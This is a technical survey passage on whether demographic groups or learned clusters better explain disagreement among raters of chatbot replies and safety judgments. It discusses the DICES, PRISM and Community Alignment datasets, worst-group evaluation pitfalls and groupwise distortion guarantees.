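Some studies find that demographics improve predictions of individual ratings. *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (Cai and Zafarani, 2026) lists among them *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig and colleagues, 2023), whose model uses a written description of each rater's demographics. Wang and colleagues mention two more approaches with gains for certain characteristics or settings. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) uses a network whose parts can specialize in different demographic groups. Its tests include unfamiliar raters and comparisons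 with models that represent individual raters without demographics. Zhang and Coltekin (2026) represent raters by features learned from their demographics.

These gains are consistent with demographic labels accounting for a small share of the variance. A good model can still gain from a share of 3%, though a poor one may not. The open question is why some studies find a gain and others don't.

Cai and Zafarani studied when demographics help a classifier predict hate-speech ratings. They randomly split a dataset of ratings into training and test sets 1,400 times. For each split, they trained one classifier on the text alone and another on the text and the raters' demographics. No comment or rater appeared in both sets, so the classifiers could not succeed by recognizing individuals. Demographics helped most when raters largely agreed about the training comments and disagreed about the test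 comments. They suggest that consistent training labels make group patterns easier to learn, while disputed test comments leave more variation for those patterns to explain.

In a favorable split, a suitable model scored 64.7 from the text alone and 66.0 with demographics, where guessing scores 50. It scored 64.5 when the demographics were shuffled among raters, which is strong evidence that the gain, though only 1.3 points, came from something real the model had learned about groups. In an unfavorable split, adding demographics did not improve the same approach's score.

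It also mattered that raters could call a comment unclear, as well as hateful or not hateful. After Cai and Zafarani removed the "unclear" ratings, median disagreement fell to 7.7% of its former level, and disagreement in the test data no longer predicted whether demographics would help. Forcing people to answer yes or no may therefore discard much of the disagreement that demographics could have explained.

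The results also depend on the model. On POPQUORN, telling three untrained language models about the rater's demographics lowered their scores by 2 to 8 points. Among trained models, the largest gain from adding demographics was 7.5 points, from 61.4 to 69.0. Another model reached 71.6 from the text alone, so the demographics may have mostly made up for the first model's weaker use of the text. Cai and Zafarani's own method uses demographics mainly when the model's prediction from the text is uncertain. It raised the stronger model's score to 75.7 on POPQUORN, but its gain on the much larger hate-speech dataset was only 0.3 points.

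Wang and colleagues offer another explanation for the mixed results: most studies score predictions one rater at a time, so individual idiosyncrasies, which demographics can't predict, obscure any small improvement from using demographics. If the idiosyncratic part of a rating has variance σ² and is independent across raters, averaging over *n* raters reduces that variance to σ²/*n*, while any systematic group difference remains. With σ² = 0.2, this part adds 0.2 to the squared error for one rater but only 0.01 for the average of 20.

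Wang and colleagues' experiments partly support this. They prompted nine language models to predict whether a given rater would find a text offensive. For individual raters, predictions that involved reasoning about the rater's demographics were about as accurate as predictions from the text alone (0.588 against 0.587, counting offensive and inoffensive labels equally). When they averaged the predictions for everyone who had rated a text, the squared error fell from 0.191 to 0.128.

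A large part of that improvement could come simply from the model varying its answers across raters. A model that sees only the text would normally give the same yes-or-no answer for every rater, so its average is 0 or 1. If 30% of people find a text offensive, answering "no" for all of them produces a squared error of 0.09. A model that answers "yes" for some raters gets closer to 30% even if it picks the wrong ones. Rerunning the test with shuffled demographics, as Cai and Zafarani did, would separate this effect from real knowledge about groups.

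A stricter test measured whether the models could predict when a group would react to a particular text differently from its usual tendency. The prompted models that reasoned about demographics beat chance by less than four percentage points, so they seem to contain some information about how groups react to specific content, but not much.

### When people disagree with themselves

Demographics explain a few percent of the variance, so well over 90% of it usually lies within groups. That within-group variance includes each person's own inconsistency, which no way of grouping people can explain, so its large share doesn't by itself show that demographic groups are the wrong unit or that clusters would do better.

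Suppose raters belong to two equally large camps with opposite views of a conversation, and a partition sorts every one of them correctly. People are sometimes careless, so each gives their camp's verdict only 80% of the time. One camp then says "unsafe" 80% of the time and the other 20%. The overall rate is 50%, and each camp is 0.3 away from it:

$$\text{between-group share} = \frac{0.3^2}{0.5 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.09}{0.25} = 36\%$$

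Even a perfect partition would leave 64% of the variance within groups. It is therefore normal for variance to be greater within groups than between them, and this isn't evidence for clusters.

Real clusters can account for a small share of the variance in labels too. The clusters of strict, middle and lenient judges of sexism were based largely on how often people said "yes", yet differences between the clusters account for only about 6% of the variance in "yes" and "no" labels. Most of the rest comes from differences between tweets, people's reactions to particular tweets, and noise.

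To measure how much of the variance comes from raters' own inconsistency, researchers have to ask the same people about the same items again, preferably after a delay. In DICES-350, each person judged each conversation only once. In DICES-990, 13 people took part in both rounds of rating, so any conversations that the same person judged twice could provide a rough estimate.

PRISM's few repeated ratings allow a rough estimate of how inconsistent individual raters are. Different people's ratings of the same reply were about six times as far apart as one person's own repeated ratings. Variance grows with the square of the gap, so raters' inconsistency would make up roughly 1/36, or 3%, of the variance in ratings of the same reply. The true figure is probably higher because people usually saw the repeated replies side by side, and it could be very different for safety verdicts.

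The more inconsistent people's ratings are, the more a raw share understates how much of the stable disagreement demographics explain. If noise made up 70% of the disagreement about the same item in DICES, as it does in the worked example, the 1.7% maximum for a single characteristic would be nearly 6% of the stable disagreement. The same correction would raise the share for clusters, so it doesn't change which partition explains more. Finding out which does requires scoring both on ratings that weren't used to form the clusters. *Value Profiles* did this, so its result for DICES-990 is better evidence for clusters than any large within-group share.

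## Whether learned clusters are real and repeatable

Value profiles predicted held-out DICES-990 ratings better than demographics did, but that doesn't establish that the raters belong to distinct groups. A clustering algorithm set to produce four clusters will do so whether the population contains four distinct groups, two or none.

Suppose raters' strictness follows a bell curve with no gaps. Cutting the curve in half gives a strict cluster and a lenient one. Their averages lie 0.80 standard deviations on either side of the overall average, so the between-group share of the variance in strictness is 0.80² = 64%. This high share could be mistaken for strong evidence of two camps, even though there are none and two people just on either side of the cut are almost identical.

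Clusters cut from a continuum can still be useful, as clothing sizes are. But the evaluator then chooses the number of clusters, which affects the worst-group score. With two equal clusters, the strictest cluster's average is 0.80 standard deviations from the overall average, and with four it is 1.27. A system would appear to serve its worst-off group worse simply because the evaluator chose more clusters.

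### What would show that clusters are real

Wu and Bodhwani warn that part of a model can predict people's comparisons well without corresponding to a stable value or a social group. An evaluator can run four checks, of which the first three resemble their recommendations:

- recluster a random part of the raters or items, and see whether the same people end up together;
- use cluster membership to predict how new raters will rate new items;
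- compare those predictions with a simpler model's, such as one model for everyone or one that uses a few past answers;
- ask the same people again later, and see whether they stay in the same cluster.

*Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the first check. It sorted players in an economic game, who could contribute to a shared pot, into six clusters, then repeated the clustering 100 times on random 80% samples. On average, players returned to their original cluster in 29.9% of the runs, compared with 16.7% under random assignment. The paper presents this as a sign of stability, but players failed to return about 70% of the time. If raters changed clusters that often, the worst-group score would apply to different people in each run.

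Even high stability would not prove that the population has separate groups. An algorithm that cuts a bell curve in half will make nearly the same cut each time, so only people near the middle will switch clusters.

The DICES-990 clusters pass the second check reasonably well, since Sorensen and colleagues tested them on held-out ratings from raters not used in training. The result on the third check is more mixed. Two clusters are more informative than a single past rating, which provides only 0.025 nats, but they only summarize the several ratings used to assign each person to a cluster.

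The fourth check matters because some ratings may not express a preference at all, but DICES and PRISM have too few repeated ratings to run it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of research in which people answered questions without holding an opinion, or formed one on the spot. In 1964, Philip Converse found that people's answers to several political questions were only weakly related to their earlier answers.

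When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from their analysis of harm ratings, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings shifted by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing any raters would flip some close votes, but they also found that the inconsistency was skewed in one direction. A clustering algorithm could therefore group inconsistent raters together and make them look like people who share a strict or lenient view of harm.

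However, retests can't show whether people interpret a question the same way. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean informative and someone who always takes it to mean emotionally supportive will both pass every retest. Clustering might separate them as if they had different values, when their answers differ because the question is unclear.

### What one comparison per person can reveal

Some datasets can't reveal hidden groups, no matter how many people contribute. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove this for data in which each person makes only one comparison between two replies. They assume that the value a person places on a reply is a weighted sum of its features, such as relevance and style (a linear reward), and that people differ only in their weights.

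Suppose length is the only feature, and half the population likes long replies as much as the other half likes short ones. Let *d* be the difference in reward between two replies for someone in the first half. That person prefers the first reply with probability σ(*d*), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Someone in the other half has the opposite difference, −*d*, and σ(−*d*) = 1 − σ(*d*). The pooled rate is therefore

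$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(d) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(1 - \sigma(d)\bigr) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

for every pair of replies. A population that didn't care about length would produce the same even split, so no algorithm can tell the two populations apart.

A third option breaks the tie. Give long, medium and short replies a length of 1, 0 and −1, and give the two camps weights of 2 and −2. If the chance of choosing a reply is proportional to the exponential of its reward, people choose as follows:

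| Population | Long | Medium | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| Prefers short | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.7% |
| Half of each | 44.1% | 11.7% | 44.1% |
| Indifferent to length | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The medium reply is rarely anyone's favorite when the population has two opposite camps, so its low share gives them away.

Chidambaram and colleagues borrow a theorem from econometrics that generalizes this. If the reward is linear and the number of people is unlimited, having each person choose once among at least three replies is enough to recover the full distribution of weights under three conditions. Extreme weights must be rare enough (as in a bell curve), the features of the replies must vary freely around zero, and people's weights must be unrelated to the prompts and replies they see. PRISM probably breaks the last condition, because its participants wrote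 their own prompts and continued with their favorite chatbot.

The theorem recovers the mix of preferences in a population but doesn't assign every person to a camp. In the example, someone who picks the medium reply is equally likely to belong to either camp.

The impossibility proof also applies less widely than the case against two-way comparisons might suggest, because it covers only one comparison per person. Two comparisons linked to the same person are enough to tell the example's two populations apart. If each person compared a long reply with a medium one twice, on different prompts, about 79% of people in the population with two camps would choose the same length both times, compared with 50% in the indifferent population.

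Recovering each person's exact weights takes much more data. Chidambaram and colleagues show that each person must make at least as many independent comparisons as the replies have features. Modern reward models represent a reply with thousands of features, but the median PRISM participant made 19 comparisons. Researchers therefore have to assume that people's tastes vary in only a few ways.

In a simulation by Chidambaram and colleagues, adding a third option improved accuracy only modestly. They created three artificial personalities, two of them exact opposites, and had each simulated user make one choice. Their method, EM-DPO, estimates how likely each user is to belong to each cluster, based on how well that cluster's model predicts the user's choices. It then retrains each model, giving more weight to its likely members, and repeats both steps. The best models for the two opposite personalities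 were 51.5% and 55.0% accurate with two options, and both were 58.4% accurate with three. Models trained with the true personality labels reached 76.0% and 77.3%, so EM-DPO failed to learn most of the difference between the personalities even with three options, when it is recoverable in theory.

EM-DPO also assumes a fixed number of discrete types, and its results depend on its starting point. Like any other clustering algorithm, it would divide preferences into types even if they followed a single bell curve.

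### Separating shared from personal preferences

PRISM and a newer dataset of chatbot preferences, Community Alignment, link many comparisons to each person, so researchers can test whether personal tastes help predict choices. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split each user's reward into a shared and a personal part. User *u*'s reward for reply *y* to prompt *x* is

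$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^{\top}\, V\,(\bar{w} + \delta_u)$$

Here *e*(*x*, *y*) is a list of 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model uses to represent the prompt and reply. The columns of *V* are directions in which replies can differ, and there are between 1 and 20 of them on Community Alignment. All users share the weights *w̄*, and *δ<sub>u</sub>* is the difference between user *u*'s weights and the shared ones. Weights can be negative, so one user can dislike what another likes.

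Setting every *δ<sub>u</sub>* to zero leaves one model for everyone. The value of the personal part is the full model's accuracy minus this shared model's accuracy.

Eldagla and colleagues studied 200 Community Alignment users with a median of 225 pairs of replies each. The full model identified the preferred reply in about 67% of held-out pairs, compared with 64% for the original reward model. The personal part contributed −0.0007, with a margin of 0.0019, so the whole improvement came from the shared part. This held when they removed the penalty that keeps personal parts small, and when they looked only at the 141 users with at least 200 pairs.

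The model's user-specific parts did not improve predictions for new users either. The shared model was right 66.6% of the time for 60 new users. Adapting it to each user with five pairs lowered accuracy to 65.4%, and adapting it with 50 pairs lowered accuracy to 66.1%. On PRISM, the direction fitted to a user predicted that user's choices no better than a direction fitted to someone else.

A method that can't detect personal tastes would give the same results, so Eldagla and colleagues planted some. They first created 60 artificial users with known tastes, who often disagreed about the same replies. A user's own direction was more accurate than another user's by 0.40. Next, they divided PRISM users into two camps and altered the numbers representing the replies so that the camps had opposite preferences. The method's accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.83. A more detailed comparison shows where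 the improvement came from:

| Data | Accuracy with one direction for everyone | Accuracy with each person's own direction |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial users (one split) | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| PRISM, nothing planted | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| PRISM, two opposite camps planted | 0.57 | 0.88 |

This is good evidence that PRISM doesn't contain two strongly opposed camps like the ones they planted, but weaker evidence against milder differences. The planted preference was half the size of a typical difference between two replies, and the only other strength they report is eight times greater, so it is unclear how weak a preference the method could find.

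They also acknowledge that all the results use one underlying reward model, that PRISM has about a tenth as much data per person as Community Alignment, and that individual preferences could exist in a form the method can't represent. Even among the artificial users, the method matched only about half to their own planted direction, so clusters based on these directions could put many people in the wrong group.

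The null result doesn't directly rule out clusters, because pooling many people's ratings can reveal a tendency too weak to measure in one person. But a clustering algorithm has to group people by individual differences of some kind, and the differences found here predicted nothing.

The study also shows that researchers can mistake a repeatable result for an unstable one. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted the shared direction separately to two halves of 941 Community Alignment users, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, where 1 means identical. But their scores for replies had a correlation of 0.92, and each direction predicted choices in the second half about equally well. Comparing clusters' members and predictions is therefore a safer test of whether the clusters reappear than comparing their fitted parameters.

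### The formatting error in LoRe

LoRe, an earlier method for personal rewards, had seemed far more accurate. It also combines a few shared directions with personal weights, but its weights can't be negative. Eldagla and colleagues found an error in its released code, which stored each preferred reply as plain text and each rejected reply as a programming list. Rejected replies therefore reached the model with extra brackets, quotation marks and commas, so a model could identify the preferred reply from the punctuation.

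With both replies in the same format, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 0.98 to about 0.59, no better than the reward model it started from. In private correspondence, LoRe's creators reportedly attributed the discrepancy with the published figures to the formatting error.

Testing on held-out data did not expose the problem, because the test replies had the same extra punctuation. Swapping weights between users probably would have exposed it. Punctuation predicts everyone's choices equally well, so a user's own weights should have predicted their choices no better than another user's weights. An evaluator can check clusters the same way, by testing whether another cluster's predictions match each rater's choices as well as those of the rater's own cluster.

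### Replies that are too alike

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that PRISM might hide real differences because the chatbots' replies are too similar. If someone who wants a religious answer sees four secular ones, their choice can reflect only something else, such as style. The researchers created Community Alignment partly to address this problem.

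The study first surveyed 15,000 people in five countries about two dimensions of values. One runs from secular and rational to traditional, and the other from self-expression (an emphasis on personal autonomy) to survival (an emphasis on economic and physical security). Participants chose among four replies to everyday requests, including one from each end of a dimension and a balanced one. Preferences varied widely within every country, but 21 language models answering in English gave almost exclusively secular and self-expressive replies, which matched only 41% of people's preference scores.

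Sets of four ordinary replies to the same prompt included a traditional reply only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues asked a single model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%, respectively.

To test whether similar replies prevent learning, the researchers ran an experiment with PRISM's opening prompts. A language model acted as the rater and always tried to choose the reply closest to one set of values, such as traditional values. The experiment used three sets of replies: ordinary ones from one model, PRISM's original ones from 21 models, and deliberately varied ones from one model. The researchers then used the rater's choices to steer Llama models toward the chosen values with four alignment methods, three of which involved further training.

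The further-trained models beat their original versions only about half the time, roughly chance, when trained on either set of ordinary replies. They won about 70% to 90% of the time when trained on the varied replies. The same artificial judge chose the training replies and scored the results, so the win rates don't measure human satisfaction. But all three sets had the same judge, so the replies are the likely cause of the difference.

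This is compatible with the planted camps in PRISM. Eldagla and colleagues altered the representations of the replies, which created a contrast that the original replies may lack. Their test suggests that PRISM has enough comparisons per person to reveal strong differences, but the experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that PRISM's replies rarely let people express differences in values.

Similar replies can't be the whole explanation, however, because personal parts also added nothing in Community Alignment, which used deliberately varied replies. One possible reason is that Eldagla and colleagues analyzed only its English comparisons, about a third of the total, and may therefore have missed many differences between countries.

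The survey gives little support for separate clusters, because people's scores formed a single peak around the balanced position, closer to a continuum than to two groups. Zhang and colleagues point out that many people still fell clearly into each combination of values, such as traditional and survival-oriented. But each person saw only about 14 relevant prompts for the two dimensions together, so random choices would also have scattered people across all the combinations. Testing whether a person's score on half the prompts predicts their score on the other half would show how much of the spread is stable.

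### Strictness or values

Clusters can be repeatable and still differ only in strictness, as the two DICES-990 clusters mostly seem to. A difference in values would appear in which content people consider worse. Imagine three clusters that judge an insult and a stereotype:

| Cluster | Calls the insult unsafe | Calls the stereotype unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 40% |
| Lenient | 30% | 15% |
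| Different priorities | 15% | 30% |

The strict and lenient clusters agree that the insult is worse. Only the third cluster has a different order of priorities.

An evaluator can separate strictness from priorities by giving each item *j* a severity *a<sub>j</sub>* and each rater *i* a threshold *t<sub>i</sub>*:

$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \sigma(a_j - t_i)$$

This model already accounts for strictness, so if cluster membership still improves predictions of held-out ratings, raters in different clusters object to different things. The usable information that Sorensen and colleagues measured on DICES-990 doesn't separate strictness from these differences, since knowing a rater's cluster can add usable information just by raising the predicted chance of "unsafe" for every item.

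Some of their DICES profiles mention particular content. One describes playful banter as "not necessarily toxic" but statements that promote illegal activity as toxic. The clusters may therefore differ in priorities as well as strictness. But a language model wrote the profiles, and it may have produced spurious reasons for what was only a difference in strictness.

PRISM's raw scores offer a way to measure strictness by itself. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, adjusted a reward model's predictions separately for each participant:

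$$\text{score} = \alpha_j \times \text{predicted reward} + \beta_j$$

The offset *β<sub>j</sub>* measures how high person *j* scores replies in general, and the slope *α<sub>j</sub>* measures how widely that person spreads the scores. Estimates from a few ratings are unreliable, so Raj moves each estimate toward the average across people. The weight on the personal estimate is τ²/(τ² + *V*), where τ² is the variance between people and *V* is the estimate's uncertainty. If τ² and *V* are equal, the result is halfway between the personal estimate and the average.

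These adjustments reduced the typical error on held-out scores from 25.5 to 23.3 points (8.6%). Most of the gain came from the offsets, so how high people score some replies helps predict how high they score others. This suggests that some people are consistently stricter, although part of the pattern could reflect topics, since some people may keep asking questions that chatbots answer badly. Demographics explained little of the variation in offsets. Of six characteristics, only gender had a link with the offset that remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it accounted for 1.8% of the variance.

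Accuracy in predicting which reply people prefer was 68.34% with and without the adjustments. This is expected, because strictness cancels out when replies are compared.

How the algorithm measures similarity also affects whether clusters reflect raters' strictness. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) had three people rate eight language models' emoji summaries of the same 290 sentences. Their average ratings were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31 out of 5. An algorithm that compares raw ratings would probably set the second rater apart as lenient, while one that uses correlations would ignore the difference in averages. The raters also differed in taste, as one gave clearly higher ratings to summaries with more emojis and another showed no such preference.

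### Why DICES and PRISM give different answers

Clusters improve predictions on DICES-990, while personal differences seem to add nothing on PRISM. Community Alignment helps narrow down the reasons:

| | DICES-990 | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment tested | safe, unsafe or unsure | which reply is better | which reply is better |
| Strictness affects the answer | yes | no | no |
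| Texts | conversations that provoke the chatbot | ordinary replies, often alike | deliberately varied replies |
| Data per person | about 400 verdicts | median of 19 comparisons | median of 225 pairs in the sample studied |
| Result | two clusters add 0.064 nats | personal part adds about nothing | personal part adds about nothing |

If scarce data or similar replies were the only obstacle to finding personal differences on PRISM, those differences should have appeared on Community Alignment. They didn't, so the kind of judgment people were asked to make is a more likely explanation. Unlike a choice between two replies, a verdict of "unsafe" depends on a person's threshold for using that label. The results from Raj also support this explanation, because within PRISM, for the same people and replies, personal adjustments improve predictions of scores but not of choices.

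This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the studies also used different methods. Sorensen and colleagues used written profiles, which can describe a complicated preference such as tolerating insults only in jokes. Eldagla and colleagues looked for simple directions in a fixed representation of the replies. The subject matter differed too, and people may disagree more about provocative conversations than about everyday requests. PRISM records both scores and choices, so applying the value-profile method to each would separate the effect of the type of judgment from the effects of the method and the subject.

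Clusters can reflect more than strictness when the questions are about values, as the political clusters on OpinionQA do. There is less evidence of this for chatbot evaluations. Clusters of safety raters help evaluators find out whether a system upsets strict users, but evaluators shouldn't describe these clusters as groups with different values before testing whether they differ in more than strictness. PRISM and Community Alignment have not yet yielded clusters of preferences between ordinary replies that are reliable enough to score.

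## How the choice of unit can reverse a ranking of methods

Even if clusters were perfectly reliable, an evaluator would still have to choose between them and demographic groups, because the two units can rank the same chatbots in opposite orders. An invented population of 100 raters is enough to produce such a reversal. The raters belong to two demographic groups, A and B, and to two clusters, X and Y, which differ in whether they want long or short answers:

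| | Cluster X (wants long) | Cluster Y (wants short) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 33 | 17 | 50 |
| Group B | 27 | 23 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

### Dissatisfied people whom demographic groups hide

Suppose one chatbot always gives long answers and another picks long or short at random with equal probability. A rater is satisfied if the answer is the length they want.

| People scored | Always long | Random length |
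|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60% | 50% |
| Group A | 66% | 50% |
| Group B | 54% | 50% |
| Cluster X | 100% | 50% |
| Cluster Y | 0% | 50% |

An evaluator who looks at the worst-off demographic group prefers the always-long chatbot, by 54% to 50%, while one who looks at the worst-off cluster prefers the random chatbot, by 50% to 0%.

The conflict isn't limited to these two chatbots. If a chatbot gives a long answer a fraction *q* of the time, and *q* is at least one half, then group B and cluster Y are the worst off, with scores of

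$$\text{group B} = 0.46 + 0.08q \qquad\qquad \text{cluster Y} = 1 - q$$

Any increase in *q* raises one score and lowers the other. Tuning the chatbot for the worst-off demographic group will make it give only long answers, while tuning it for the worst-off cluster will make it choose the answer length at random.

The demographic scores are less extreme than the cluster scores because each demographic group contains people from both clusters. Satisfaction depends only on a person's cluster, so a demographic group's score is a weighted average of the two cluster scores and can't be lower than the worse one. Demographics account for 1.5% of the variance in satisfaction with the always-long chatbot, about as little as in many of the real datasets.

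Conditioning the chatbot on demographics changes nothing. Most people in both A and B want long answers, so a chatbot that follows each group's majority gives everyone long answers. Conditioning on clusters would satisfy everyone and raise both demographic scores to 100%, but before that change, the demographic scores barely show that 40 people aren't getting the answers they want.

It is debatable whether the random chatbot is really better. Like the proportional chatbot in Barreto and colleagues' example, it satisfies fewer people on average but doesn't disappoint the same people every time.

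### A failure that clusters hide

Now suppose that users can set the length themselves, so the clusters' disagreement no longer matters. An "uneven" chatbot satisfies 70% of group A and 50% of group B, whatever their cluster, perhaps because it often misunderstands a dialect common in B. An "even" chatbot satisfies 58% of everyone. The uneven chatbot's cluster scores are

$$X: \frac{33 \times 70\% + 27 \times 50\%}{60} = 61\% \qquad\qquad Y: \frac{17 \times 70\% + 23 \times 50\%}{40} = 58.5\%$$

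| People scored | Uneven | Even |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60% | 58% |
| Group A | 70% | 58% |
| Group B | 50% | 58% |
| Cluster X | 61% | 58% |
| Cluster Y | 58.5% | 58% |

The uneven chatbot ranks first by worst cluster score but second by worst demographic score. In practice, its half-point lead among clusters would count as a tie. An evaluator would need about 78,000 independent ratings of each chatbot from cluster Y for that lead to be twice its standard error, compared with about 300 from group B for the eight-point demographic gap. More seriously, the 20-point gap between groups A and B shrinks to 2.5 points between the clusters, because both clusters contain many people from each group, much as the four DICES-990 clusters had similar demographics.

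A clustering algorithm might detect the problem if it had many ratings of the uneven chatbot, because people in B would rate that chatbot lower on average. Clusters learned from ratings of other chatbots would not reveal the problem if those chatbots understood both groups equally well. Both groups also want the same thing, a chatbot that understands them, so a method that looks for differences in preference would not find any.

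Neither unit is therefore the stricter test in general. Scoring by cluster is more sensitive when a chatbot fails people with a particular taste, while scoring by demographic group is more sensitive when it fails a group regardless of taste. Scoring all four combinations of group and cluster would catch both failures, but each combination contains only 17 to 33 people, and samples that small create a statistical problem.

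### Why more groups mean a lower worst score

Worst-group scores tend to fall as the number of groups rises, even when a chatbot serves everyone equally well. Like the lowest individual score, the worst-group score partly reflects bad luck. If the true satisfaction rate is *p* everywhere, and each of *G* groups supplies *n* ratings, the expected worst score is roughly

$$p - E_G\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

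Here *E<sub>G</sub>* is the average of the largest of *G* random draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 1.03 for four groups. The formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives about 1.77 for sixteen.

Take a chatbot that satisfies 60% of people in every group, and 400 ratings:

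| Partition | Standard error of a group's score | Expected worst score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 groups of 100 ratings | 4.9 points | about 55% |
| 16 groups of 25 ratings | 9.8 points | about 43% |

Most of the 12-point drop comes from the smaller groups, since sixteen groups of 100 ratings would still give about 51%.

Comparing worst-group scores from different partitions can therefore reverse a ranking. A better chatbot that satisfies 63% of people would have an expected worst-group score of about 46% on sixteen groups of 25, below the 55% that the poorer chatbot gets on four groups of 100. A researcher could make the same error by comparing the worst score over a few clusters with the worst score over many demographic combinations and concluding that the demographic groups are less well served.

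Measures of the gaps between groups have a similar bias. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the variance between groups' observed scores is on average the true variance plus the average sampling variance of a group's score. In the example, the true variance is zero, but the observed scores of sixteen groups of 25 would typically have a standard deviation of about ten points. Lum and colleagues also simulated 5,000 people split evenly into groups, varying the number of groups from 5 to 150. All six common measures they tested overstated the inequality, and the error grew with the number of groups.

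Group size matters as well as the number of groups, because estimates for small groups are especially noisy. A few groups of very unequal size can produce more bias than a larger number of equal ones. Clusters are often unequal in size, as those of the sexism judges were.

Lum and colleagues found that the bias can change a conclusion on real data. They trained a classifier on US census records from 1994 to predict who earned more than $50,000. The usual method indicated, with high statistical confidence, that the classifier correctly identified high earners at different rates across age and racial groups. After they corrected for sampling noise, they could no longer rule out equal rates. The smallest age group made up 0.1% of the test data.

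In image classification, the number of groups can also change which training method looks best. For *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues redrew photographs in different visual styles and defined each group as a combination of subject and style, such as one plant species in one style. They compared seven training methods on between 4 and 144 groups. As the number of groups grew, ordinary training, which ignores the groups, caught up with methods designed to protect the worst-off group. With 144 groups, no other method that lacked group labels significantly outperformed ordinary training on any of the eight datasets.

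Noise in the worst-group score can't explain all of this. More groups also meant more subjects and styles to learn from, and Mussard and colleagues suggest that this variety itself made the models less biased. Another of their results does point to noise. On a plant dataset with 64 groups, choosing a method's training settings by worst-group accuracy on validation images led to a worst-group accuracy of 59.5% on new images, while choosing them by ordinary accuracy led to 64.3%. Selecting for the worst-off group can therefore make its results worse, though on five other datasets the difference was smaller or went the other way.

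The choice of groups can also change the ranking when group scores are averaged instead of taking the worst. Wu and Bodhwani point out that when parts of a model have equal weight, splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence even though nobody has changed their mind. Splitting a group can affect average scores in the same way. If clusters X and Y count equally, the always-long and random chatbots tie at 50%. If an algorithm splits Y in two, say by taste in humor, the always-long chatbot's average falls to 33% and the random one wins. If it splits X instead, the always-long chatbot wins with 67%.

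### Scoring a method on its own groups

An evaluation is circular if it tests a method on information already used to build the method or define the groups. For example, an evaluator might form clusters from some ratings and then score the clusters on the same ratings. Suppose each of 100 people gives ten ratings of a chatbot that truly satisfies everyone 60% of the time. If an algorithm puts the 50 least satisfied people in one cluster, that cluster will score about 48%. If the evaluator instead split the people at random, the lower-scoring half would score about 59%. On new ratings, both groups would score about 60%, so testing on held-out ratings removes this problem.

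Held-out ratings don't help when a method is trained or conditioned on the same groups that the evaluator scores. The earlier example of groups A and B and clusters X and Y can illustrate this if group A also wants formal answers and group B informal ones. People give an answer 100 points if its length and tone are both right, and 50 if only one is. One developer conditions a chatbot on demographics, and another developer conditions one on clusters. Each chatbot gives each of its groups the length and tone most popular within that group.

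The demographic chatbot uses the right tone for everyone but gives everyone long answers. The cluster chatbot gives everyone answers of the right length. It uses a formal tone for X, where A is the majority, and an informal tone for Y, where B is.

| People scored | Conditioned on demographics | Conditioned on clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 83 | 83 |
| Group B | 77 | 73 |
| Cluster X | 100 | 77.5 |
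| Cluster Y | 50 | 78.75 |
| Worst demographic group | 77 | 73 |
| Worst cluster | 50 | 77.5 |

Each chatbot scores higher than the other on the groups its developer used, and would still do so with unlimited ratings from new people. The scores show that both developers achieved their aims, but not which aim was better.

A test on the groups a method was built around can still be fair. If an evaluator has a separate reason to care about group B, such as a history of unequal treatment, B's score matters whether or not the developer also used that group. But a win on the method's own groups can't support a general claim that the method is better for people who disagree. Published comparisons are also worth checking for claims of this kind.

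### Guarantees for every group at once

Shirali and colleagues proved that anonymous comparisons can't reveal which response gives people the highest average reward. A method can still get close, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proves how close it can get for every group at once.

They consider one prompt with a fixed list of responses. Each user values each response between 0 and 1, and a group's welfare is the average value its members get. A "lottery" is a set of probabilities for giving each response. Distortion compares a chatbot with the best single lottery for the group:

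$$\text{distortion} = \frac{\text{group's welfare under its best single lottery}}{\text{group's welfare under the chatbot}}$$

A distortion of 1 means the chatbot does as well as that lottery, and a distortion of 2 means it does half as well. Distortion can be below 1 if the chatbot gives different lotteries to different members of the group. A chatbot that knew everyone's cluster would satisfy all 100 people in the invented population, while the best single lottery satisfies 60, so its distortion for the whole population would be 0.6.

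The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The developer names the groups before training. They can overlap.
- The chatbot knows which groups each user belongs to, both in training and afterwards.
- Each training user makes one comparison between two responses.
- A user who values the responses at *u* and *v* picks the one worth *u* with probability σ(β(*u* − *v*)), where σ is the logistic function. This is the Bradley–Terry model. The number β is the same for everyone and measures how reliably people choose the response they value more.

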